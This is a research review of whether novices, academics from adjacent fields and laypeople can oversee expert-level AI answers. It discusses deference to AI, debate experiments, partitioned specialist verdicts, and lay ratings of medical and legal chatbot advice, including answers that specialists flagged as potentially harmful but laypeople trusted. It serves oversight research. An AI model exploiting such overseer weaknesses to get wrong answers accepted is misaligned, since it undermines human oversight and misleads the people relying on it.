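*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with the models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

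On one test, unaided novices scored 5.1%, experts 22.2% and assisted novices 27.7%. The share of the gap closed is therefore

$$\frac{27.7 - 5.1}{22.2 - 5.1} = 1.32$$

By this measure, the novices' result was better than perfect, but on many of the tests the models scored higher alone than the novices did with them. On another test, assisted novices scored 25% and experts 33%, while a model alone scored 49%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The study was designed to measure how much the models help people, and its figures are not evidence of oversight.

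*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, reports a similar benefit. Novices trusted the AI more than experienced tutors did, which made them more accurate overall but also more likely to accept its mistakes.

### Evidence without a verdict

People may do better if they see the AI's evidence but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by asking raters whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a majority vote of unaided raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Leaving those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

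The researchers then tried ten versions of AI help on different groups of raters. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they benefited where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. Having raters with this kind of help judge the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that steered them more strongly became harmful.

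*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Its participants checked answers that an AI had drawn from documents. Those who saw relevant passages were faster than those who had the full document, and about as accurate. Those who saw an AI's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

This method suits fact-checking because most people can see whether a quotation supports a sentence. But a layperson may not understand a list of symptoms and test results without a diagnosis. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' Study 2 could find plenty of evidence online and did not beat the AI, though they had read its verdict before searching. A trial on medical or legal questions could show people the evidence first and the verdict later, or not at all.

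### Debates before human judges

In Study 1, reading arguments for both sides may have helped people catch errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested full debates on 507 people without expertise in the topics. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair was about whether an aircraft accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for a statement the researchers assigned, and the judge could ask questions.

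Judges who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, and those who heard only one side went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's gain is statistically significant, but it somewhat overstates the benefit of debate because the group started below chance. Its members would have improved to about 50% by replacing their first answers with random guesses. With roughly 90 judges in the group, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

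Other results in the same study make the benefit more believable. Another group read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%. The discussion did not improve accuracy further. When the researchers combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Three-quarters of the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right.

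*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that human judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one side, this time on claims about COVID-19. Judges who already held mainstream views benefited most. Among sceptics, debate mainly reduced overconfidence. Someone with a firm wrong belief may therefore gain the least from debate, and a lay overseer who has just read an AI's wrong answer could be in that position.

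Both studies compared debate with an AI that had to argue for an assigned answer, whereas an ordinary user would ask the AI what it thinks. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, picked the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. People who copied its answers would have been right far more often than the human judges were. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of oversight had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a modern frontier model, and Carro and colleagues did not make that comparison. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

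Language models were a poor guide to how the human judges would behave. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Researchers using a weak model in place of a layperson could easily have concluded that debate is harmful.

### What a copier would have scored

A simple test of any such trial is to ask how well someone would have done by adopting the AI's answer every time.

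| Trial | Score from always copying | Score of people with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban, conversation (Study 1) | 75% | 71% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, web research (Study 2) | 75% | 73–74% |
| Oversight tasks, three possible answers | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Oversight tasks, smaller questions | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Science and technology, one-sided argument | About 50% | 48.8% |
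| Film details, no money at stake | Near 0% | 9.2% |

In every trial but the last, people scored within about four points of what they would have scored by copying all the model's answers. But they didn't always copy. In Study 1 they were right on 82% of the questions the model got right and 37.5% of those it got wrong, for an overall accuracy of 71%. Someone could get the same overall accuracy by copying most answers, picked at random, or by judging each one carefully but badly.

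The catch rate reveals deference if the researchers also know how people score on the same questions without the AI. Recchia and colleagues got these unaided scores by asking for an answer before showing the AI's. This takes little extra work, but it may reduce the deference it is meant to measure, because committing to an answer first can make people rely on the AI less, according to research that Jain and colleagues cite.

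Making the AI wrong much more often also reveals whether people are deferring to it, because copying its answers is no longer a good strategy. But trusting an AI that is usually right can be sensible, and such an experiment makes people who do so look gullible.

Assigning the AI's side at random avoids some of these problems. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and the AI argues for the right one half of the time. If people accept a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, then

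$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad a - b = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

The difference $a - b$ is zero for anyone who always accepts or always rejects the AI's answer. For Carro and colleagues' judges of one-sided arguments, it is about −3 percentage points. In Study 1, people accepted 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones, so the difference, calculated from the separate scores, is about 20 points. Part of that difference is due to the 20 conversations in which the model gave the right answer. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the AI's argument in advance, but they then need wrong arguments as convincing as the right ones, and on expert questions that usually means paying experts to write or check them.

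## Comparisons of specialists, academics from other fields and laypeople

The trials of AI advice mostly varied the help given to similar people. Other researchers have given the same material to judges with different backgrounds. Few of these comparisons involve AI, but they are relevant to every oversight study, which must choose whether its non-experts will be members of the public or academics from another field, such as physicists judging a legal answer.

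### Irrelevant brain science

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether people think more highly of an explanation when it mentions the brain. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that study and reports a larger one modelled on it.

Participants read about 18 findings, one of which was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read versions that also said brain scans link the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, an addition that improves neither explanation.

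Weisberg and colleagues had 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts rate such explanations from −3 to +3. All three groups rated good explanations higher than bad ones. The brain sentence raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations but not the experts', and it lowered the experts' ratings of good ones. About a term of neuroscience apparently did not protect the students from this effect, though the sample of 22 was small.

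Väth and colleagues recruited 430 people at six levels of education, including 73 with a degree in natural sciences but no doctorate in neuroscience. In their fitted model, replacing a bad explanation with a good one doubled the odds that a person would give a higher rating. For comparison, the table shows how adding the irrelevant sentence about the brain changed the same odds.

| Highest level of education | People | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
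|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| University degree in another subject | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

The irrelevant sentence had as much effect as a real explanation on people with only a high school diploma, but almost no effect on science graduates. However, the model assumes that the effect changes by the same factor from each group to the next, so the estimate for science graduates partly reflects the groups above and below them.

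Experts resisted the brain sentence, but they were not significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference on a seven-point scale, and some experienced neuroscientists rated restatements 2 or 3. In an earlier study, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor's *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or philosophy judged explanations. According to Väth and colleagues, the experts in that study gave good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. It is therefore unclear whether experts are better at this task.

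A careful reader doesn't need to know neuroscience to notice that a sentence only restates the finding, so these experiments provide little evidence about the expertise gap itself. However, they suggest that if an AI pads a wrong answer with accurate but irrelevant technical detail, laypeople will be more impressed than scientists from other fields.

These results also suggest that if a study compares two kinds of judges on only a few questions, the outcome may depend more on the questions than on the judges. Ratings differed from one finding to another about as much as they differed between good and bad explanations. Väth's team had also used a single finding in a yearly classroom exercise with 887 students in total, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 had taken part.

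### Historians, students and fact-checkers

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared how ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University judged unfamiliar websites. Historians might be expected to do well because they judge sources for a living. Only one fact-checker had a doctorate, and seven had no degree higher than a bachelor's. Participants thought aloud while working on a laptop, and they could leave a page and search the web at any time.

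In one task, participants spent up to five minutes on each of two articles about bullying. One was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other was on the website of the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look official. Participants got two points for a specific, correct description of a site, one for a vague description and none for a wrong conclusion, such as judging the two organisations equally trustworthy.

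| Group | Average for the College's site (of 2) | Average for the Academy's site (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

All the fact-checkers thought the Academy's site more reliable. Many historians thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College's. The historians differed widely. Given the standard deviation that Wineburg and McGrew report, their average score of 0.7 for the College's site is possible only if three got full marks, one got a single point and six got none. By the same reasoning, none of the 25 students got full marks.

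Historians and students mostly stayed on a site and studied its logo, domain name and description of itself. One fact-checker instead left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. He came back to the article 80 seconds later. Wineburg and McGrew call this reading laterally.

On this task, knowing how to check sources mattered more than having a doctorate. But judging online sources is the fact-checkers' job, so they were not outsiders to the task. The historians were in the position of an overseer from an adjacent field, since they had learned a related skill on printed documents in archives. That skill helped them somewhat, as they scored significantly higher than the students on the Academy's site, but it didn't lead most of them to leave the page.

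Lateral reading is attractive for training overseers because it can be taught. *Lateral reading* (2021), a study of an online course for college students, cites several earlier projects in which school and college students became better at judging online material after teachers showed them the fact-checkers' methods.

This finding may not carry over to AI answers, though. The scoring rewarded people for finding out who was behind a site, and lateral reading does that using the kinds of evidence Goldman recommended to novices, such as a speaker's interests and standing among other experts. An AI's answer to a question about surgery has no organisation behind it whose history would reveal a mistake. The overseer can only look up the claims, and participants in Recchia and colleagues' Study 2 did that for 20 minutes per question without beating the AI. Knowledge of the subject may be harder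 to replace here. Wineburg and McGrew mention a study by Lucassen and Schraagen in which people who knew more about cars were better at detecting errors in Wikipedia.

### Reviewers near and far from a research proposal

Scientists who review grant applications regularly judge work that is close to their own field but outside it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a grant competition. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 reviewers from inside and outside that field and randomly assigned each 15 proposals, which gave 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it.

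Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Over the range of distances in this group, scores differed by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. That is large, because the scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after the researchers removed the differences between proposals and between reviewers. If only the closest experts' scores had counted, proposals would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

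Of the three explanations Boudreau and colleagues considered, the one that fitted best was that experts notice more about a proposal, and that much of what they notice is faults. For example, it may take a specialist to see that the chosen strain of mouse never develops the disease being studied, whereas anyone in medicine can see that the disease is important. The second explanation was that distant reviewers simply knew less, but that should have made their scores more erratic and no higher on average. The third was that close reviewers were protecting their own interests, but then other patterns in the data should have looked different.

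If the same is true of AI answers, overseers from adjacent fields will accept more of them than specialists do and catch a smaller share of the errors. Adding more overseers of the same kind would not fix this, because they would all be too lenient. Comparing two AI systems would also be unwise if specialists had judged one and outsiders the other.

Nobody knows how good the proposals were, however, so the experiment cannot show that the lenient reviewers were wrong. Boudreau and colleagues think the specialists' rankings were more meaningful, especially among the best proposals. But reviewers also marked down highly novel proposals, by about as much as they marked down those in their own field, although a little novelty raised a proposal's score. The highly novel proposals may have been less promising. If they weren't, experts may also undervalue a correct answer from an AI when it departs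 far from what they know.

Close reviewers are not always harsher. Boudreau and colleagues cite an earlier study of committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, that found a bias in favour of researchers close to the committee. Members of those committees knew whose work they were judging and discussed it with one another, so acquaintance could have influenced their judgements, which wasn't possible in the blinded experiment.

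### Did medical or legal experience help?

Recchia and colleagues seem to test the effect of experience directly in their Study 2, which used AI answers. They asked their freelancers about experience in medicine, law and constructed languages, and none of the three made a significant difference to how much confidence people placed in the correct answers. But of the 116 participants, including ten who never saw the AI's answers, only 16 reported experience in medicine, ten in law and three in a constructed language.

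The analysis also combined all the topics, so it did not ask whether people with medical experience did better on the medical questions. An advantage on a quarter of the questions shrinks to a quarter of its size in the overall score. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the four topics were equally common and that people's scores had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, midway between those of the two main groups. With 16 people who have medical experience and 81 who don't, the standard error of the difference between them is

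$$5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{81}} = 1.4 \text{ points}$$

so an overall difference would have to reach about 2.7 points to be significant. The same calculation for the other two kinds of experience gives the following.

| Experience | People | Share of questions in that field | Overall difference needed | Advantage needed in their own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 16 | 1/4 | 2.7 points | 11 points |
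| Law | 10 | 1/2 | 3.3 points | 7 points |
| Constructed language | 3 | 1/4 | 5.7 points | 23 points |

These figures are only a guide, because the researchers analysed people's stated probabilities rather than their scores. Still, they would probably have detected a large benefit from legal experience. They could have missed an effect of medical experience, even if it raised accuracy on the surgery questions by several points. The result for constructed languages provides almost no evidence, because three people are too few and their language may have been Esperanto.

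"Experience" was also defined fairly loosely. A student of medicine or law would have answered yes to the question given in *Confirmation bias*, but may know little about surgery or the rules of evidence. The rest of the group was well educated, and 88 of the 116 had at least a bachelor's degree, including six with doctorates. That may have narrowed the difference between people with and without relevant experience.

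General ability may have helped a little. In Study 1, the share of answers people judged correctly had a correlation of 0.25 with their score on a numeracy test and 0.15 with their score on a formal logic test. Neither test score was a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for other factors. But each person judged only four questions, so the measure of accuracy was noisy, which would make a real relationship look much weaker.

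Skill at searching is another candidate. Two people who used only web searches outscored all 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. Recchia and colleagues tried to pass this skill on to a newer model, GPT-4o, by training it on 72 written records of how those two had researched their questions. The model then wrote imaginary search records for new questions, which didn't improve its answers. Written records may leave out what makes a person good at searching, such as a sense of which page to distrust. Or the method may have failed simply because an imaginary search turns up no new facts.

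### What the judge already believes

People with the same training can judge the same material differently if they start from different beliefs. In two experiments in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They considered the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed and criticised the same study when it didn't.

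Similarly, judges with mainstream views gained the most accuracy from the AI debates about COVID-19 described earlier. Their prior beliefs were about the topic, but Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers will also have beliefs about the AI. A person whose job is to check a very capable system may assume that it is usually right, and may be able to guess its answer before reading it. Hiding the answer would then not fully prevent deference.

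Specialists have this problem too, because they have more opinions about their field than outsiders do. Someone from a neighbouring field with no stake in the answer might judge a disputed question more fairly. To test this, researchers would have to ask for each judge's view before showing the AI's answer, then analyse the judges who were initially right separately from those who were initially wrong.

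### Ruling out one option

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) asks much less of people from other fields than the studies described so far, which had them judge the whole answer. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to say what is wrong with a patient but able to say that it is not heart disease. The paper shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from many such verdicts, even without an answer key.

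Suppose every question has $K$ options and each option belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the right answer, and if not, they can rule out one option.

The estimate comes from the questions where the specialist ruled out an option. Let $A$ be the AI's accuracy and $h$ the share of these questions on which the AI picked that option.

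1. When the AI is right, it never picks the ruled-out option.
2. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them, so the two coincide with probability $1/(K-1)$.
3. The AI is wrong on a share $1-A$ of the questions, which gives

$$h = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A = 1 - (K-1)\,h$$

For example, suppose 400 patients each have a disease of the heart, lungs, kidneys or blood. A randomly chosen specialist will say yes for about 100 and no for about 300. If the AI picked the ruled-out organ for 20 of those 300 patients, its estimated error rate is $3 \times 20/300$, or 20%, and its estimated accuracy is 80%.

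Such verdicts contain less information than full answers. The standard error of this estimate is 4.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for 300 questions with known answers. To get the same precision, the researchers would need

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

times as many verdicts. That is 3.5 times as many in the example. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many.

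Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing question sets. On US medical licensing questions, they used 300 ruled-out options to estimate the accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small model, at 92.7%, the same figure they got from the full answer key. For sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, with a standard error of more than 16 points, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. The researchers generated the verdicts from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show how well real specialists would do.

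The derivation depends mostly on its second step. That step holds if the researchers choose the specialist at random and every specialist gives a correct yes or no. It fails if people choose which option to rule out, because they will tend to choose an obviously wrong one, while a good AI's mistakes tend to be plausible. For example, an AI might be right 80% of the time and always choose the same plausible option when it is wrong.

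| How often people rule out the plausible wrong option | AI's answers that match the ruled-out option | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of the time | 4% | 88% |
| 33% of the time, as the formula assumes | 6.7% | 80% |
| 50% of the time | 10% | 70% |
| Always | 20% | 40% |

Random assignment does not fully remove the danger, because a cardiologist may still answer "I'm not sure", most likely when heart disease is plausible but wrong. If the researchers drop those cases, the verdicts will not cover the plausible wrong options, and the AI will look better than it is. Yin and colleagues list uncertain answers, biased answers and overlapping fields as problems for future work, and point to existing methods that might handle some of them.

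Specialists can also wrongly reject a case that does belong to them. If they do so 10% of the time in the four-organ example, an AI that is 80% accurate will appear 73% accurate, and one that is 95% accurate will appear 86% accurate. As with errors in an answer key, these mistakes matter more as the AI gets better.

If the AI has already answered, the researchers can use a simpler method and ask the specialist in the option it picked. When the AI says "kidney disease", for example, the kidney specialist's yes or no shows whether it was right. A randomly chosen specialist can detect a wrong answer only if they cover either the true option or the one the AI picked. The chance of this is $2/K$, or half with four options and one in eight with 16. Random assignment still has two advantages. The researchers can use the same verdicts to score any number of AI systems, and the specialists don't see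 an answer that might sway them.

Both methods require someone who can recognise each option. They suit a patient whose disease lies in one of several known fields, or a software fault that could be in any of several components (another of Yin and colleagues' examples). They don't help with a disease that no specialist has ever seen, since every specialist would say no.

### What an academic from another field brings

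An overseer from an adjacent field is useful when a mistake breaks a rule that holds in every field. For example, an AI might recommend a drug because three of 200 patients died on it and six of 200 died on a comparison treatment. A physicist who has never studied medicine can work out that if the drug were no better than the other treatment, nine deaths would still split at least that unevenly about half of the time. Many laypeople would see only that half as many patients died on the drug. But the physicist wouldn't know that doctors had stopped using the comparison treatment years ago, and might never think to ask.

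Much of this is plausible but unproven. The evidence that scientific training protects people from irrelevant detail is fairly good. The best evidence on search skill comes from fact-checkers, whose skill had little to do with any doctorates they held. None of the experiments above tested knowledge of statistics separately. General skills also have clear limits, since skilled non-experts with full access to the web got only 34% of the GPQA questions they tried right.

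A better test would have physicists, doctors, lawyers and laypeople all judge the same physics, medical and legal answers. Each professional group would serve as the experts on one set of questions and as adjacent-domain overseers on the other two. If doctors and lawyers catch more mistakes in physics than laypeople do, the difference measures the value of general training, and the remaining gap between them and the physicists measures the value of knowing the field. Researchers should also record everyone's numeracy and search skill, because people who earn doctorates may have been good at such tasks before they started their degrees.

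The right judge depends on which future situation a study is meant to represent. If an AI is slightly ahead of the experts, its overseers would know the field well, so specialists are the natural stand-ins, with a panel or a later result to settle who was right. If an AI has discovered things in some science that no human knows, its overseers will probably still be trained people who understand evidence but lack the decisive facts. Someone from an adjacent field represents those overseers better than a layperson does.

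A panel of specialists who each rule out one option represents a problem that spans more fields than any one person can master, although each part is familiar to somebody. Laypeople best represent the public, who already use AI advice on subjects they haven't studied. They may also be the closest available match for humans in the more extreme case where an AI reasons with concepts no human has learned and a doctorate in any field would help little.

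## Patients and clients relying on AI advice in medicine and law

Participants in the trials of AI advice were given the question, often with a short list of possible answers. Outside the trials, a patient with stomach pain or a tenant with an angry landlord has to work out what to tell the AI, and then decide whether to act on its reply. Many people already do this. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a post by the UK law reform charity JUSTICE, reports a survey of 3,287 people from around the start of 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% said they had used a chatbot for help, information or advice.

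Researchers who study such users are rarely interested in oversight, and a bad outcome in their studies can have several causes. The person may fail to notice that the AI's answer is wrong, or favour an answer because it reads well. They may also leave out a fact that the AI needed, which is not a failure to judge the answer.

### The missing fact

The largest drop in accuracy was in a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, as described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,298 members of the public tried to identify the condition in medical scenarios. Language models working alone named the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the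 models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and people who used them did no better than a control group without AI.

In most of the earlier trials, people scored about as well as they would have by copying the AI's answer every time. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who copied the AI's answer would have scored about 95%, but only if they had first told the model everything in the scenario.

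The two percentages do not show where the right answers were lost. People may have told the model too little, or the model may have named the right condition without persuading them. If nobody already knew the answer or guessed it, at most $34.5/94.9$, or 36%, of the model's right answers survived both steps. That could happen if 60% survived each step, since $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, or if 36% survived one step and all survived the other. In most of the failed conversations that Chang and colleagues examined for *ChatBench*, GPT-4o had not given the right answer. If medical conversations are similar, much of the loss happens before people have a right answer to accept or reject.

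Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Doctors know which questions to ask, but a patient using a chatbot has to guess which details matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real conversations about health, found that users may unintentionally leave out context and that some ask leading questions that invite the AI to agree with them.

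*LexPilot* (2026), a study of legal advice in Chinese civil cases, includes a small experiment on what people leave out when they describe a case. Eight law students and eight students of other subjects read the claims and facts of real cases for two minutes each, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the person suing. The two groups' messages were about equally long, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important, while the other students included 68.1%.

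That difference may matter more than it appears to, because a case can depend on several facts. If people mention each of three facts independently at these rates, law students will supply all three 65% of the time and the other participants 32% of the time. But the task also tested memory, and the chess experiments showed that people remember best what they recognise as meaningful. Someone who has spent months arguing with a landlord will remember more about the dispute than a student who has read about it for two minutes, but may still not know which details to mention.

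An overseer who sees the whole case and the AI's answer cannot fail in this way. Bean and colleagues' result is worrying for patients, but it is weak evidence about whether a layperson can judge an expert answer.

### Answers that worry a specialist

Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, had patients and specialists rate the same AI answers. They took 100 questions from a German website where physicians answer patients, and had GPT-4 answer them too. Without knowing who had written each answer, 64 patients rated the physicians' and GPT-4's answers from 1 to 5 for empathy and for whether the answer would have helped them. Fifteen specialists, three from each of five fields, did the same for questions in their own field. They also assessed whether each answer was correct and whether it contained potentially harmful advice, so their judgement served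 as the reference standard.

Patients and specialists both preferred GPT-4's answers to the physicians'. Patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.04 for usefulness and the physicians' 2.98, while specialists rated them 4.51 and 3.55 for correctness. But 16 of GPT-4's answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist. Specialists rated these answers 3.93 for usefulness, compared with 4.59 for the rest, but patients rated them no lower than the others. Patients were unlikely to know some of the relevant facts, such as that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

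This is weaker evidence than it looks that laypeople miss problems experts see, because the experts often missed them too. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists raised the flag. If the other two gave their usual ratings, the one who objected must have rated the answer about two points lower, since $3 \times (4.59 - 3.93) \approx 2$. In that case, most of the specialists who read these answers noticed no more wrong with them than the patients did. The survey also asked only the specialists about harm and correctness, so the patients had less reason to look for problems.

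Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked laypeople more directly whether answers were valid. GPT-3 answered 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors advise the public, and four physicians rated the accuracy of its answers. The researchers selected 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy answers and added 30 written by HealthTap's doctors. Each of 96 people then judged ten randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs without knowing each answer's source.

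| Answers | Share that people called valid | Trust (1–5) | Own understanding of the answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

People accepted the high-accuracy AI answers only 8 percentage points more often than the low-accuracy ones. If all the low-accuracy answers were wrong, people caught 13% of them. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and they were right about half the time. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

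However, many of the low-accuracy answers may not have been wrong. An answer could fall in that group if three physicians said "maybe" to its accuracy and the fourth said "yes". At least three of the four physicians also knew that the answers came from an AI, which seems to have lowered their ratings. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. The reference standard was therefore probably too harsh on the AI, and the 13% may make laypeople look worse than they were.

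One published example shows how easily a layperson could miss a mistake. A HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. That sounds like sensible caution to a reader who doesn't know the usual cause.

It may be easier to choose the better of two answers than to say what is wrong with either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared a chatbot's answers with those of physicians in 70 cases. All three preferred the physicians' answer in at least 68 cases. But the beginner found factual errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. Their agreement, on a scale where 1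 is perfect, was 0.94 on which answer was better and 0.49 on which answers contained errors. Three evaluators are too few to show how much training adds, but the contrast still matters for overseers because they usually see only one answer.

### A chatbot's legal advice and a lawyer's

The best-known comparison in law is *Objection Overruled!* by Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), which reports three experiments with a total of 288 UK residents. GPT-4o and three lawyers answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on questions people had asked on Reddit. In the first two experiments, each participant read 18 pieces of advice, half by GPT-4o and half by the lawyers, and said on a scale from 1 to 9 whether they would feel confident acting on each one.

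| Participants | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who did not know the source | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 78 others who did not know it | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| 50 who knew it | 7.42 | 7.30 |

People who did not know the source were significantly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on lawyers' advice, though the difference was small and they were fairly willing to act on both. In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each text was to have come from a lawyer. A typical participant shown one text of each kind would have rated the lawyer's higher 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

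Schneiders and colleagues did not have anyone check the quality of the advice in this experiment, but they recommended that legal experts do so. Until then, nobody can say whether participants were wrong to prefer GPT-4o.

Some of GPT-4o's answers conflict with the lawyer's. A person building a metal fence said the council had told them to put up a plain timber one. GPT-4o cited two sections of planning law and advised them to comply. The lawyer said the general rules limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, unless the property is listed or lies in a national park or conservation area. If the lawyer was right, a client who followed GPT-4o's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build. Another person's father had a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer presumed this meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained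 what that says. GPT-4o used the name as given and described an offence of obstructing the road. Both answers to each question look like legal advice, and the text gives a layperson little help in judging which is right.

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), four lawyers each reviewed ten chatbot conversations in their own field of law. They commented separately on whether the chatbot got the law right and whether its service met professional standards. Researchers could ask laypeople the same two questions about these conversations to see whether they mistake a professional manner for correct legal advice.

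### Why people like an answer

GPT-4o's legal advice was shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but it scored as harder to read on a standard readability formula. The legal results therefore do not fit the explanation that laypeople simply prefer text that is easy to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers may also have put readers off by hedging more. One lawyer described a tenant's argument for keeping a dog as hard to make, while GPT-4o's answer to the same question contained no such warning.

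In the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, people said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', although the answers did not differ significantly in length or readability scores. Some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and broken sentences, which these measures may not capture.

Lay ratings also depend on how an answer is written and who people think wrote it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants rated chatbot and physician answers to questions from a public forum. They rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality, trust and empathy. Those answers had more structure, more praise for seeking help and more signs of listening. But participants also gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a physician had written, whoever the actual author was. The highest ratings went to chatbot answers attributed to a physician.

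None of this shows that people prefer good style to good content, because the AI's answers may have been better in both. To separate the two, researchers need answers that differ in only one. Stanford University (2026) describes a study that matched AI answers to law professors' answers in length and structure, but the judges were law professors rather than lay people, and the questions came from teaching rather than from clients.

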